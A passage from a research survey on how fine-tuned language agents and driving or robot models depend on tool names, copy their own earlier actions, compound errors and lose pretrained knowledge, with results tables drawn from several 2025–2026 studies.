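Renaming did little damage in several environments, including TextCraft, a crafting game, and SQLGym, where the agent writes database queries. Gu and colleagues attribute this to these environments having few names to learn and many demonstrations of each. TextCraft has three commands and SQLGym has one format marker, compared with 13 action names in ALFWorld and 26 in SciWorld. On this account, an agent that has to learn many tools from limited data is more likely to memorize. Gu and colleagues suggest breaking complicated demonstrations into simpler ones that each cover one tool.

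The number of names can't be the whole explanation, because WebShop has two and produced the worst collapse. Task length may also matter. In SQLGym, the agent typically writes one query and finishes, so a formatting mistake has little chance to compound.

Results on SQLGym suggest that pretraining can also make a model depend on a particular label. The only change there was to the label that marks a block of code as SQL. Before fine-tuning on these trajectories, Gemma 3 4B kept writing the old label, almost seven times per task when a synonym replaced it. Its score fell from 9 to 1. After fine-tuning, it scored 5 with the old label and 7 with the new one. Code blocks labelled "sql" are common on the web, so the model probably picked up this habit in pretraining. In the earlier two-feature example, this corresponds to a model that starts with its weight on the cue.

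### When a familiar name gets a new meaning

Renaming removes the old cue, but a harder test leaves it in place and makes it wrong. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, include such a test in a broader study called OpenAgent. They consider four kinds of shift:

- The user's request changes, for example by becoming vague or full of irrelevant detail.
- The tools change their names, functions or order of use.
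- The feedback changes, as when a tool returns an error or nothing at all.
- The whole domain changes, such as from looking up addresses to registering patients, while the underlying steps stay the same.

They built a sandbox with 12 tools for looking up places, distances and ticket prices, using invented names and phone numbers so that the model couldn't answer from memory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways. One version cloned 6,050 demonstrations. The other learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers in the right format. These are the percentages of 880 test questions that each version answered correctly. Where the researchers altered three tools one at a time, the figure is the average:

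| Change | Cloned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Tool has a synonym as its name | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool has a random identifier as its name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Old name remains but has a new function | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tool reports that another has replaced it | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Request contains irrelevant detail | 75.2 | 61.0 |
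| Tools' order of use is reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| New domain | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Synonyms look less harmful here than in PIPE, partly because only one tool changed at a time and many questions didn't need it.

The fourth row is the most informative because the old tool's name conflicts with its description. "get_adult_cost_by_name" was still in the list, but its description now said that it calculated service fees and must not be used for ticket prices. A new tool with an unfamiliar name calculated ticket prices instead. The second row is the control, since the new tool had the same name there but the old name was not in the list. Adding the misleading old name lowered the cloned model's accuracy from 78.5% to 49.8%, a loss of more than a third. The reinforcement-trained model lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

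The original Qwen model's accuracy also fell by about a quarter, from 27.2% to 20.8%. On this test, cloning therefore seems to have made the model more dependent on names, while reinforcement learning left that dependence roughly unchanged. The comparison is rough because the original model answered so few questions correctly. With the misleading name, the cloned model was still more than twice as accurate as the original, whereas the ALFWorld agent ended up worse than it was before fine-tuning.

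Lv and colleagues think reinforcement learning helps because the model has to try its calls and gets no reward when they fail, whereas the demonstrations contain only calls that worked. The feedback tests fit this explanation. When a tool returned a message that another tool had replaced it, the cloned model often carried on as though the call had succeeded, while the model trained with reinforcement learning switched to the replacement. But the reinforcement learning run also used a learning rate 30 times lower, so its model may have kept more of its original behaviour because its weights changed less.

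Irrelevant detail in the request lowered the reinforcement-trained model's score by 30 points, a much larger drop than the cloned model's. When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, the cloned model usually ignored the error and gave an answer. The reinforcement-trained model often mentioned the error but still made up an answer, perhaps because every question in its training had a solution.

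### Training with changed tools

Lv and colleagues' remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, alters 30% of the demonstrations. Some altered demonstrations have reworded tool names and descriptions. Others include unexpected feedback followed by the right correction, or a fatal error followed by a refusal.

The remedy reduced the accuracy loss on the ticket-price version of the misleading-name test from half, with ordinary cloning, to about 4%. It also raised refusals of impossible tasks from 0.2% to 99.6%. Losses were smaller with the remedy in tests where a tool pointed to its replacement and where the order of tools was reversed, although the starting losses in that comparison don't match the paper's detailed results.

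Training on each kind of disturbance mainly fixed the corresponding failure. Training only on fatal errors raised refusals to 99.2% but left a loss of 38.9% on the misleading-name test. Training had a similar effect on robots in LIBERO-Plus, where extra demonstrations helped much more with the changes they included than with others. Lv and colleagues generated their disturbances without using the specific test variations, but the general types overlap, so the results don't show how the agent would handle an unanticipated kind of change.

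Tajdini and colleagues try to overcome this limit by training the agent to treat equivalent tools alike. They show the agent the same task under two sets of tool names and penalize it for choosing differently. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second set of probabilities from the first, which is zero when the two match. If the agent gives two tools probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the first set of names, but 0.6 and 0.4 under the second, the penalty is about 0.31.

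This training raised AgentLM-7B's score with "find" and "press" from 5.5 to 76.0. When the researchers swapped "search" and "click", so that each name suggested the other action, the score was zero both before and after training. They therefore also used an adapter that showed the agent neutral identifiers instead of the real names and translated each call back to the real name.

If a tool has only been renamed, an engineer can add a translation layer instead of retraining the agent, provided someone knows which new name corresponds to which old one. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) proposes a related fix that checks and repairs a call after the model has written it. Neither approach helps an agent understand a tool that does something new.

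### Newer agents

Newer small models seem to rely more on tool descriptions. Tajdini and colleagues added a cheaper equivalent of the correct tool under a new name and asked the agent for a cost-effective option. They ran similar tests for speed. An agent that relied on the familiar name would pick the wrong tool. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 24.2%, and after reinforcement learning on tool use it still fell from 73.3% to 29.3%. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model of similar size, fell only from 84.2% to 83.1%, and reinforcement learning didn't make the model more fragile.

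Qwen3.5-4B did much worse, at 55.3%, when the request didn't mention cost or speed. This result is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the familiar tool still does the job and the user hasn't asked for anything else.

The evidence on frontier agents is less direct. GPT-5-mini is the newest model in the PIPE study. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) tested ten larger or more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon contains long jobs across several software applications. The researchers made 12 altered versions of each task by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool definitions.

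| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Every model's score fell, but the two best-known models lost far less than AgentLM did in WebShop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest ordinary score on APEX-Agents and lost almost half of it, so a high ordinary score did not guarantee a small drop. Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, each run once, so small differences between models mean little.

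These scores combine changes in all four places, so they don't isolate the effect of changed tools. The tool changes also differ from PIPE's, where the new name works and the prompt explains it. In AgentPerturb, the tool list may contain a name that the underlying program doesn't accept, or leave out a tool altogether, so an agent can fail even if it reads every description carefully.

Xu and colleagues report the effect of each type of tool change separately for only one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Giving a tool a false description reduced success by 21.1 points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one reduced it by about five. The groups are tiny, so the 21.1-point drop is a net loss of only four tasks out of 19. Still, a false description should do little harm to an agent that relies only on names. Hunyuan-3-High appears to use descriptions, which helps it when a tool's name changes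 but misleads it when the description is wrong.

Agents may not notice that kind of error. Xu and colleagues read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the original task but failed a version with a changed tool or some other alteration. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that its instructions, context or tools had been altered.

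## Do language agents copy their own earlier actions?

Small language models often copy their own earlier actions. Larger ones are less likely to repeat an action just because it appears often in their context, but they still settle too early on familiar options and repeat tool calls that return no new information. Some also make more mistakes when their context contains earlier mistakes.

Wen and colleagues expect the copycat problem, familiar from driving, when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its input. A language agent can always recover its past actions easily while its full history is in the prompt, because the prompt contains them word for word. But its successive actions are less often strongly correlated. A driver mostly keeps doing the same thing, while an agent that has just searched for a flight usually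 has to do something else next.

A language agent also has instructions that state its goal, and it can reason in writing before it acts. Both should make copying less likely. But language models learn in pretraining to continue patterns in text, which is why a few worked examples in a prompt can teach them a task. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents mistakenly treat their own past replies as examples of this kind.

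### The repeated button

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on bandit tasks. In one version, the model chooses among ten buttons with different average rewards and tries to earn as much as it can in 50 presses. The prompt lists its earlier presses and what each earned. The model reasons briefly, then names a button. To do well, it has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then press it most of the time.

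To test for copying, the researchers wrote histories in which a random policy had pressed the buttons, and then repeated the last press up to 100 times. They measured the model's uncertainty about its next press by the entropy of its probabilities $p_a$ for the buttons:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

With natural logarithms, $H$ is about 2.30 if all ten buttons are equally likely and about 0.50 if one button has probability 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each.

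The smallest model grew more certain as the repeats increased, and it chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias. Repeating the most frequent choice is a poor rule, because a randomly chosen button has only a 10% chance of being the best. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time and grew less certain as the repeats increased.

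The larger model instead favoured the most rewarding button it had tried so far, so it stopped exploring. In ordinary games with ten buttons, the two larger models tried 6.5 on average and the smallest tried four, and they tried hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45% of them. Without written reasoning, models of all three sizes tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons.

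This greedy behaviour isn't copying, since it depends on the rewards. When the 27-billion-parameter model had to try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the best standard algorithm in the comparison. It could use the evidence well, but it didn't collect enough by itself.

### Knowing the right choice without making it

That algorithm is called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In its standard form, it gives each button the value

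$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average reward, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it and $t$ is the total number of presses. The player presses the button with the highest value. Suppose button A has averaged 0.5 over eight presses and button B 0.3 over two. Their values are about 1.26 and 1.82, so UCB picks B, which it knows less about. An untried button has an infinite value, so UCB tries every button before it repeats any.

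Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the highest-valued button among those it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). By the researchers' definitions, these two choices can differ only while some button is still untried, so in those cases the model's reasoning correctly identified an untried button, but the model pressed one it had already tried.

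*PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the test with three buttons and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps, and in those steps it chose the right button 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. A version trained to read research papers efficiently reached 50.3%.

Current models still sometimes choose a wrong action even when they can correctly answer questions about the situation. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models for the next action at 19,663 moments in agent tasks such as household games and customer service. They separately asked for facts about each situation, such as whether the last action had worked. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 chose a correct action 88.4% of the time. In 85% of its mistakes, it answered every factual question correctly.

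The last figure exaggerates the gap. GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of cases, so most of its mistakes would fall among those cases even if answering correctly had no effect on which action it chose. It chose the wrong action in about 10% of the cases where it answered every question correctly and in 30% of the others. Answering the factual questions correctly also doesn't guarantee that a model can work out what to do next.

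Li and colleagues therefore created situations in which the facts fully determine the right action. They tested fast models that choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning. Some of these models answered every factual question correctly and always chose the right action when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to work from the full history. A simple program that combined the models' own factual answers chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time, so these models had the information they needed but failed to combine it.

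Written reasoning can influence what an agent does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers moved the start of an agent's reasoning from one decision in a grid world to another, and the agent's action followed the transplanted reasoning. This is a closer link between reasoning and action than Manalu and colleagues found in some driving models. However, the 2026 paper also concludes that some failures come from how agents turn information into action.

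### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$ and never recovers from an error, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of making a mistake within 69 steps. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy doesn't stay constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then showed them one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when answering without reasoning, even the best of these models was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

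A longer context alone could explain this. To test that, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the addition made on that turn, so if the total should be 45 but is recorded as 40, a model that adds 7 and answers 47 is correct. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong totals rose.

Larger models handled long histories better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors. But even these models got worse as the number of errors in the history increased, so size didn't help here as it did with frequency bias. The models weren't copying a particular answer, because each turn needs a new total. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models made more errors because that was the most likely continuation of a history full of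 them.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting models without this training to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Reinforcement learning may help because it rewards success instead of likely text. Another possible reason is that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned. Limiting the history to recent turns also helped a model that didn't reason, which fits the second explanation.

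Language agents can perform worse with their full history than with only the most recent rounds. Wan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 across eight environments with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. The older GPT-4o-mini averaged 64.6 with the full history and 66.0 with the last six rounds, though it did better with the full history in the household tasks of ALFWorld (62.0 against 52.5). They also found that when a model wrote a reply, it attended especially to the words at the same positions in its earlier replies. This suggests imitation, but an attention pattern doesn't show that the earlier replies caused the action.

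*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. In software engineering, agents made errors on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. However, a hard part of the task or a file the agent has already damaged can also cause several errors in a row. To show that the earlier errors themselves are responsible, an experiment has to change the history while keeping the task the same, as Sinha and colleagues did.

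Agents also carry wrong intermediate results into later steps. In the data-analysis tasks of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), this was the most common of the errors specific to long tasks, which made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. An agent can reuse a wrong result without becoming more likely to make new mistakes, so this is weaker evidence that past mistakes change how the model behaves.

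### Repeated tool calls

When a tool call fails, agent software usually adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect on six small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, comparing the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. Adding the failure to the context raised the average probability of the failed call from 0.06 to 0.54.

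To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that didn't say whether the call had worked. Let $C$ be the context before the failed call $a$, and let $o_{\text{neutral}}$ and $o_{\text{error}}$ be the two replies. The change in the call's log-probability then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

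$$\Delta_{\text{message}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{error}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}})$$

The first part, which comes from having the call in the context at all, accounted for 83% of the increase. Clearer error messages and an instruction not to repeat failed calls hardly changed the probability of a repeat. Within each model family, the larger model copied less. Gumaan warns against extrapolating from such small models to large ones.

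A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gave what looks like the opposite result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result. In one example, an agent had to count servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, so each search returned the same server. Chen and colleagues then took 300 histories and sampled Qwen3-8B's next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

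Differences in model size and in the choice of calls may each explain some of this. Gumaan picked calls that the models would rarely have made themselves, so most repeats had to come from copying. Chen and colleagues used calls the agent had chosen, which it was likely to choose again if the context hadn't changed. When Gumaan let a small model act freely, deleting its failed calls from the context raised the share of failures that were exact repeats from 31% to 80%. An agent can therefore repeat a call either because it copies its history or because the earlier call is missing from its context.

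Forgetting matters in practice because software often summarizes long histories to save space. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less with a full history than the other Gemini models tested, but summaries nearly tripled its rate. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the looping, because in a quarter of its summarized runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

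Loops often accompany failure. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs with loops and 12% of those without, but harder tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. Rahman and colleagues found that repeated actions usually followed from an earlier mistake. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, the share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Similar training raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

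### What comes from pretraining and what fine-tuning adds

Copying doesn't require fine-tuning on agent demonstrations. Gumaan and Schmied and colleagues both found it in general-purpose models before doing any such fine-tuning. Schmied and colleagues think frequency bias comes from supervised pretraining, because cloned policies have a similar bias. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the pretraining. Gumaan's models had also been trained to follow instructions, which usually involves imitating example answers, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

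Imitation can also produce loops without broad pretraining. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on recorded walks through a graph. At some points, a walk either moved towards the goal or went back to the start. Suppose the teacher goes back with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the correct next step, but the student can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is correct. The student then learns to go back with probability $p$ and to take each of the $n$ steps with probability $(1-p)/n$. If $p$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 5, it goes back with probability 0.3 and takes each step forward with probability 0.14. A student that always takes the most likely action therefore keeps going back, although its teacher moved forward 70% of the time.

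The same thing may happen when a small language model imitates a large one. When always choosing the most likely next word, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating text in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. Imitation may not account for the whole difference, because the student is much smaller and smaller models loop more. These loops were in written reasoning, not in tool calls.

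Fine-tuning on suitable demonstrations can make agents repeat their earlier actions less. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on 32,000 games played by UCB, after which it performed about as well as UCB, with or without written reasoning. This agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to experiment by imitating an expert who experiments. It also fits the account of when the copycat problem arises, because UCB often switches buttons early in a game, so copying the last press would imitate it poorly. On Chen and colleagues' tasks, cloning successful runs reduced the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 42.7%, but the success rate also fell, from 25.1% to 21.3%.

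Reinforcement learning weakened the copying but didn't remove it. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model on the rewards its button presses earned. With up to ten repeats in the history, the trained model chose the frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still chose that button often when there were many repeats. The share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points, and a bonus for pressing untried buttons raised it further, from 50% to 70%. Without written reasoning, the trained model barely matched the original model with reasoning.

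None of these studies runs the repeated-action test on the same model before and after cloning ordinary agent trajectories. That comparison would show how much copying the cloning adds, and might help explain why some fine-tuned agents keep using old tool names.

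## How much pretrained knowledge survives fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning often makes a model much worse at answering questions. Some of this decline probably comes from losing the ability to reply in the expected form. Models that answer badly also sometimes act better in unfamiliar conditions than models that answer well.

To measure what survives, researchers can give a VLM and the driving or robot model built from it the same questions. A wrong answer from the fine-tuned model doesn't always mean that it has lost the knowledge. It may have the knowledge but fail to put it into words, or it may have picked up a habit such as answering yes. If unreadable answers count as wrong, then

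$$\text{score} = r \times a$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that are readable and $a$ is the accuracy on those. Suppose a VLM gives only readable answers and gets 80% of them right. If fine-tuning makes 40% of its answers unreadable and changes nothing else, its score falls to 48%. On yes-or-no questions, that looks like guessing.

### What CausalDriveBench tests

*CausalDriveBench* applies this method to driving. It sorts visible objects by their effect on the car. Suppose the car is crossing an intersection on a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and another vehicle parked on the right shoulder. The light is active because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is dormant because they don't affect the car now but would if they stepped into the road. The parked vehicle is a distractor because it is easy to see but has no plausible effect on the car's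 behavior.

More precisely, an object is active if its absence for the past two seconds would have altered the car's speed, acceleration or change of heading. It is dormant if it isn't active but could become so within half a second through one realistic action of its own. Otherwise, it is a distractor.

The questions come at four levels. In this scene, they might be:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
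| Causal discovery | Which of these objects is letting the car proceed? |
| Association | Is the parked vehicle the reason the car is proceeding? |
| Intervention | Would the car have to brake if the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk? |
| Counterfactual | The car did proceed. Would it have done so if the light had been red? |

An intervention question is about what a change would do, while a counterfactual question is about what would have happened if the past had been different, given what actually happened.

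The 7,285 questions come from scenes in nuScenes. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a diagram of the causes in each scene, and people reviewed every diagram and corrected 46% of them. In a later check of 365 questions, an independent annotator disagreed with the official answer on only three. Dormant objects were harder to tell apart from the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, two annotators reached 0.63 for dormant objects, 0.87 for active objects and 0.91 for distractors.

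There are also 1,000 counterfactual trajectories, which show where the car should go if the change described in a question happened. A language-model agent planned these paths, and a program rejected any that hit something or left the road.

The test covered ten driving VLAs and three VLMs. The best, the VLM Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score 45.8%, because about five in six questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options. Four of the driving models scored below chance.

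### Losses in four matched pairs

Four of the driving models can be compared with a VLM from the family they started from. These are percentages of correct answers before and after driving training:

| VLM | Driving model | All questions | Active objects | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenREAD | 66.0 → 63.8 | 56.7 → 69.8 | 73.5 → 60.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | RecogDrive | 62.9 → 54.3 | 64.7 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 45.9 |
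| Qwen3-VL-8B | UniDrive-VLA | 66.0 → 54.9 | 56.7 → 65.9 | 73.5 → 47.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | Alpamayo-1.5 | 70.6 → 36.9 | 68.7 → 46.4 | 72.0 → 32.7 |

Overall losses range from 2.3 to 33.7 points. The RecogDrive pair isn't an exact match because RecogDrive started from InternVL3, but the researchers tested the later InternVL-3.5 instead.

In all four pairs, driving training hurt performance on distractors more than on active objects, and three of the driving models improved on active objects. The paper concludes that driving training makes models attribute the car's behaviour to conspicuous but irrelevant objects. On questions about whether such an object explained the car's behaviour, UniDrive-VLA answered correctly 15.4% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

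A habit of saying yes could produce a similar pattern, because the right answer to most distractor questions is no. Results on another type of question support this suspicion. These questions give two independent reasons for the car's behaviour and test whether the model understands that one makes the other less necessary. SimLingo scored 72.5% on these two-reason questions but only 14.3% when it had to reject a conspicuous distractor, while Orion scored 12.1% and 94.1%. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two scores is −0.89. The researchers attribute high scores on the two-reason questions to a habit of saying no, but that habit would also have raised scores on the distractor questions. The models seem to differ widely in how readily they say yes, whatever the scene shows.

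A tendency to answer yes can't fully explain the results, because yes isn't an option in the multiple-choice questions. When asked to pick the object that was affecting the car, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 58.5% of the time, OpenREAD 87.9% and UniDrive-VLA 82.4%. RecogDrive also beat its VLM, 87.6% to 73.8%. Driving training may therefore have taught these models something about real causes while making them worse at ruling out false ones.

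Alpamayo-1.5 is the exception, falling from 86.8% to 47.2% on the same multiple-choice questions. Unreadable answers may account for part of this drop. They did affect Orion, which got every multiple-choice question wrong but 68.7% of the yes-or-no questions right. The researchers attribute Orion's zero to a failure to read its answers. They don't report how many of Alpamayo-1.5's answers were unreadable, so we can't tell how much of its drop comes from lost knowledge and how much from failing to follow the answer format.

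The models' written explanations depend less on the answer format. Two language models graded them from 0 to 2 for qualities such as identifying how an object affects the car. Alpamayo-1.5 averaged 0.71, well below Cosmos-Reason-2's 1.19, so formatting errors don't fully explain its poor results. RecogDrive's explanations scored slightly higher than those of its VLM (1.25 against 1.19), even though its answers were less accurate.

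### Inside the model that lost most

The researchers also looked for the damage inside Alpamayo-1.5. They recorded each layer's internal state for many questions and estimated how many independent directions those states varied in. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction $i$, this effective number is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

This measure is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and $k$ if it spreads evenly over $k$ directions. For questions at the first three levels, the last ten layers of Cosmos-Reason-2 averaged between 43 and 58 directions. The last ten layers of Alpamayo-1.5 averaged between 1.4 and 3.7 and hardly changed the model's prediction of the next word. OpenREAD's last layers used more directions than those of Qwen3-VL-8B, so driving training doesn't always reduce the number of directions.

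A language model selects its words in its last layers, so their collapse could leave it unable to express what its earlier layers still represent. On counterfactual questions, the number of directions did recover, and the accuracy gap between the two models was smallest (18.3 points), but the last layers still had little influence on the next word.

The researchers suggest that some models lost more than others because of the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5 was rewarded for reasoning that matched the path it planned, which may have tied its reasoning to ordinary driving. OpenREAD was rewarded for answering driving questions correctly, regardless of the path it planned. RecogDrive's reinforcement learning trained only the planner and left the VLM unchanged, so the VLM's loss must have come from earlier training.

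This explanation is plausible but rests on three models, which also differ in their backbones and training data. The researchers say this isn't a controlled experiment, since they did not retrain any model with a different reward. OpenREAD also practiced answering questions because of its reward, so it may have kept its answer format better without keeping more knowledge.

### Do better answers go with better paths?

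Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had a correlation of only −0.1 with error in the planned path. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths, on average 0.68 metres from the recorded ones, but ranked seventh on the questions. The researchers describe causal answers and path accuracy as statistically independent.

Thirteen models are too few to establish that, because a measured correlation of −0.1 in a sample this small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The models also produce paths in different ways, and those that output coordinates as text tend to do worse than those with a dedicated planning network. The ordinary paths come from nuScenes, where a planner can do well by extrapolating the car's past motion without understanding the scene.

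The counterfactual trajectories are a better test because the right path differs from the recorded one. Most models handled them badly. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD changed its path in the right direction in 48.7% of cases, more than twice as often as any other model, although its score on the questions was below chance. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 16.8% of cases and Cosmos-Reason-2 in about 14.7%, under a slightly different grading scheme. Alpamayo-1.5 had lost almost half its score on the questions but was no worse at adapting its path.

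These prompts describe a change that the camera images don't show, so a model may fail because it relies on the images over the text. The same problem affects another experiment, which used a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light. The researchers replaced the models' written reasoning with statements that a pedestrian was approaching, that the light had turned red, or that the car should speed up, turn left or turn right. Alpamayo-1.5 planned the same path every time. OpenREAD did too when it had the camera images, but when the researchers hid them, its path began to follow the text.

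Alpamayo-1.5 still ignored the text when the researchers hid both the images and the car's past motion. This result is more telling, though the model had probably never trained under such conditions. The experiment used only one scene, so it shows that a path can be independent of the reasoning, but not how often this happens. Manalu and colleagues edited explanations in many scenes and found a modest effect on the same model.

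### Robot models that stop answering

Fine-tuning on robot data can almost completely destroy a model's ability to answer questions about images. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on robot data alone and tested it on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

A model that could no longer recognize any object but still answered yes or no at random would score about 50%. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving readable answers, which is unsurprising because fine-tuning trained it only to produce movements. The score is weak evidence of what the model can still recognize.

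Yu and colleagues also co-trained the model on equal numbers of robot examples and general question-and-answer examples. Scores on POPE and three other tests still fell steeply. This is stronger evidence of lost knowledge, because the training included question answering throughout.

How much is lost depends heavily on the training. *VLA-GSE* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the same backbone on LIBERO demonstrations, and the model kept part of its ability. Its score on RealWorldQA, which has questions about photographs of everyday scenes, fell from 70.9% to 33.7%. The paper also reports that OpenVLA scored zero on several tests, including multiple-choice ones where Prismatic, the VLM it was built from, scored 39% and 66%. Guessing would have scored well above zero, so OpenVLA must have lost the ability to answer in the required format.

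### Tests that need no words

A robot can also show what it knows by acting. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, built eight tasks in which a simulated arm has to put a carrot on the board that shows a named symbol or colour. The carrot is always easy to grasp, so the difficulty lies in choosing the board. They gave Prismatic the opening image and asked whether it could see the named board and where it was. These are the success rates in per cent:

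| Boards show | Prismatic, answering | OpenVLA, placing |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69 | 69 |
| Odd or even numbers | 45 | 43 |
| Laundry symbols | 37 | 30 |
| Shapes | 59 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 |
| Arrows | 47 | 26 |
| Weather icons | 62 | 32 |
| Public-information signs | 62 | 24 |

OpenVLA's success with colours shows that it could do the task when it recognized the target. The prompt for Prismatic offered left, centre and right as positions, which suggests that each scene had three boards. If so, random placing would succeed about a third of the time, and OpenVLA did no better than that on five of the eight kinds of board.

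Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the model forgot kinds of knowledge that its robot data never required. They think knowledge of colour probably survived because it is directly useful for controlling the arm and robot data already contain colour cues. This matters for long-tail shift because web pretraining should help with things like symbols that never appear in the demonstrations.

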